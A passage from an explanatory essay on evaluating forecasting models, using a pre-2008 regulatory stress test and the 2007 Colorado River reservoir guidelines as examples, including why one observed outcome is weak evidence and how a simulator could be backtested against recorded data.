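The regulator could have noticed at the time that the model was outdated, because re-estimating it on new loans would have raised the forecast of defaults from 2005 onwards. But nobody in 2006 knew how house prices would change. Frame and colleagues point out that a crisis worse than the test scenario doesn't prove that the scenario was badly chosen, since guarding against every possible crisis could cost more than it is worth. The test also ignored future business, and loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the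 damage.

### One river, one future

Reservoir plans are harder to check. In 2020, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Review of the 2007 Interim Guidelines & 7.D. Report* evaluated the 2007 Colorado River rules that the new study will replace. The Water Desk's *Milestone Colorado River management plan mostly worked amid epic drought, review finds* (2020) reported the review's conclusion that the rules had mostly worked and had prevented an official shortage. The government declared the first official shortage in August 2021.

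A single real-world outcome is a weak test of a pass rate. Suppose one analyst had given a policy an 80% chance of avoiding a shortage and another had given it 40%. Avoiding a shortage is only twice as likely under the first estimate as under the second, so one success does little to show which analyst was right.

The policy also changed in 2019, when the states added drought plans with voluntary cuts in water use to keep Lake Mead from falling to critical levels. The reservoirs' condition after that reflects both the cuts and the 2007 rules. Operators are right to respond to a drought, but their response means we can't observe how the original policy would have performed.

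Analysts can still check parts of the prediction before the final outcome is known. While preparing the 2007 rules, the Bureau of Reclamation found that inflow from August 2006 to May 2007 was substantially lower than its draft analysis had projected, and it updated the modelling in June 2007. The error was in the assumed conditions, and correcting it required no change to the simulated reservoirs.

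Analysts could test the simulator by entering the inflows and releases recorded since 2007 and comparing the simulated lake levels with the actual ones. They could then run the original rules on the same inflows to estimate what would have happened without the 2019 cuts. Eighteen years of monthly records would provide 216 comparisons of lake levels but only one sequence of river flows, so they would test the simulator far better than they would test the distribution from which scenarios are sampled.
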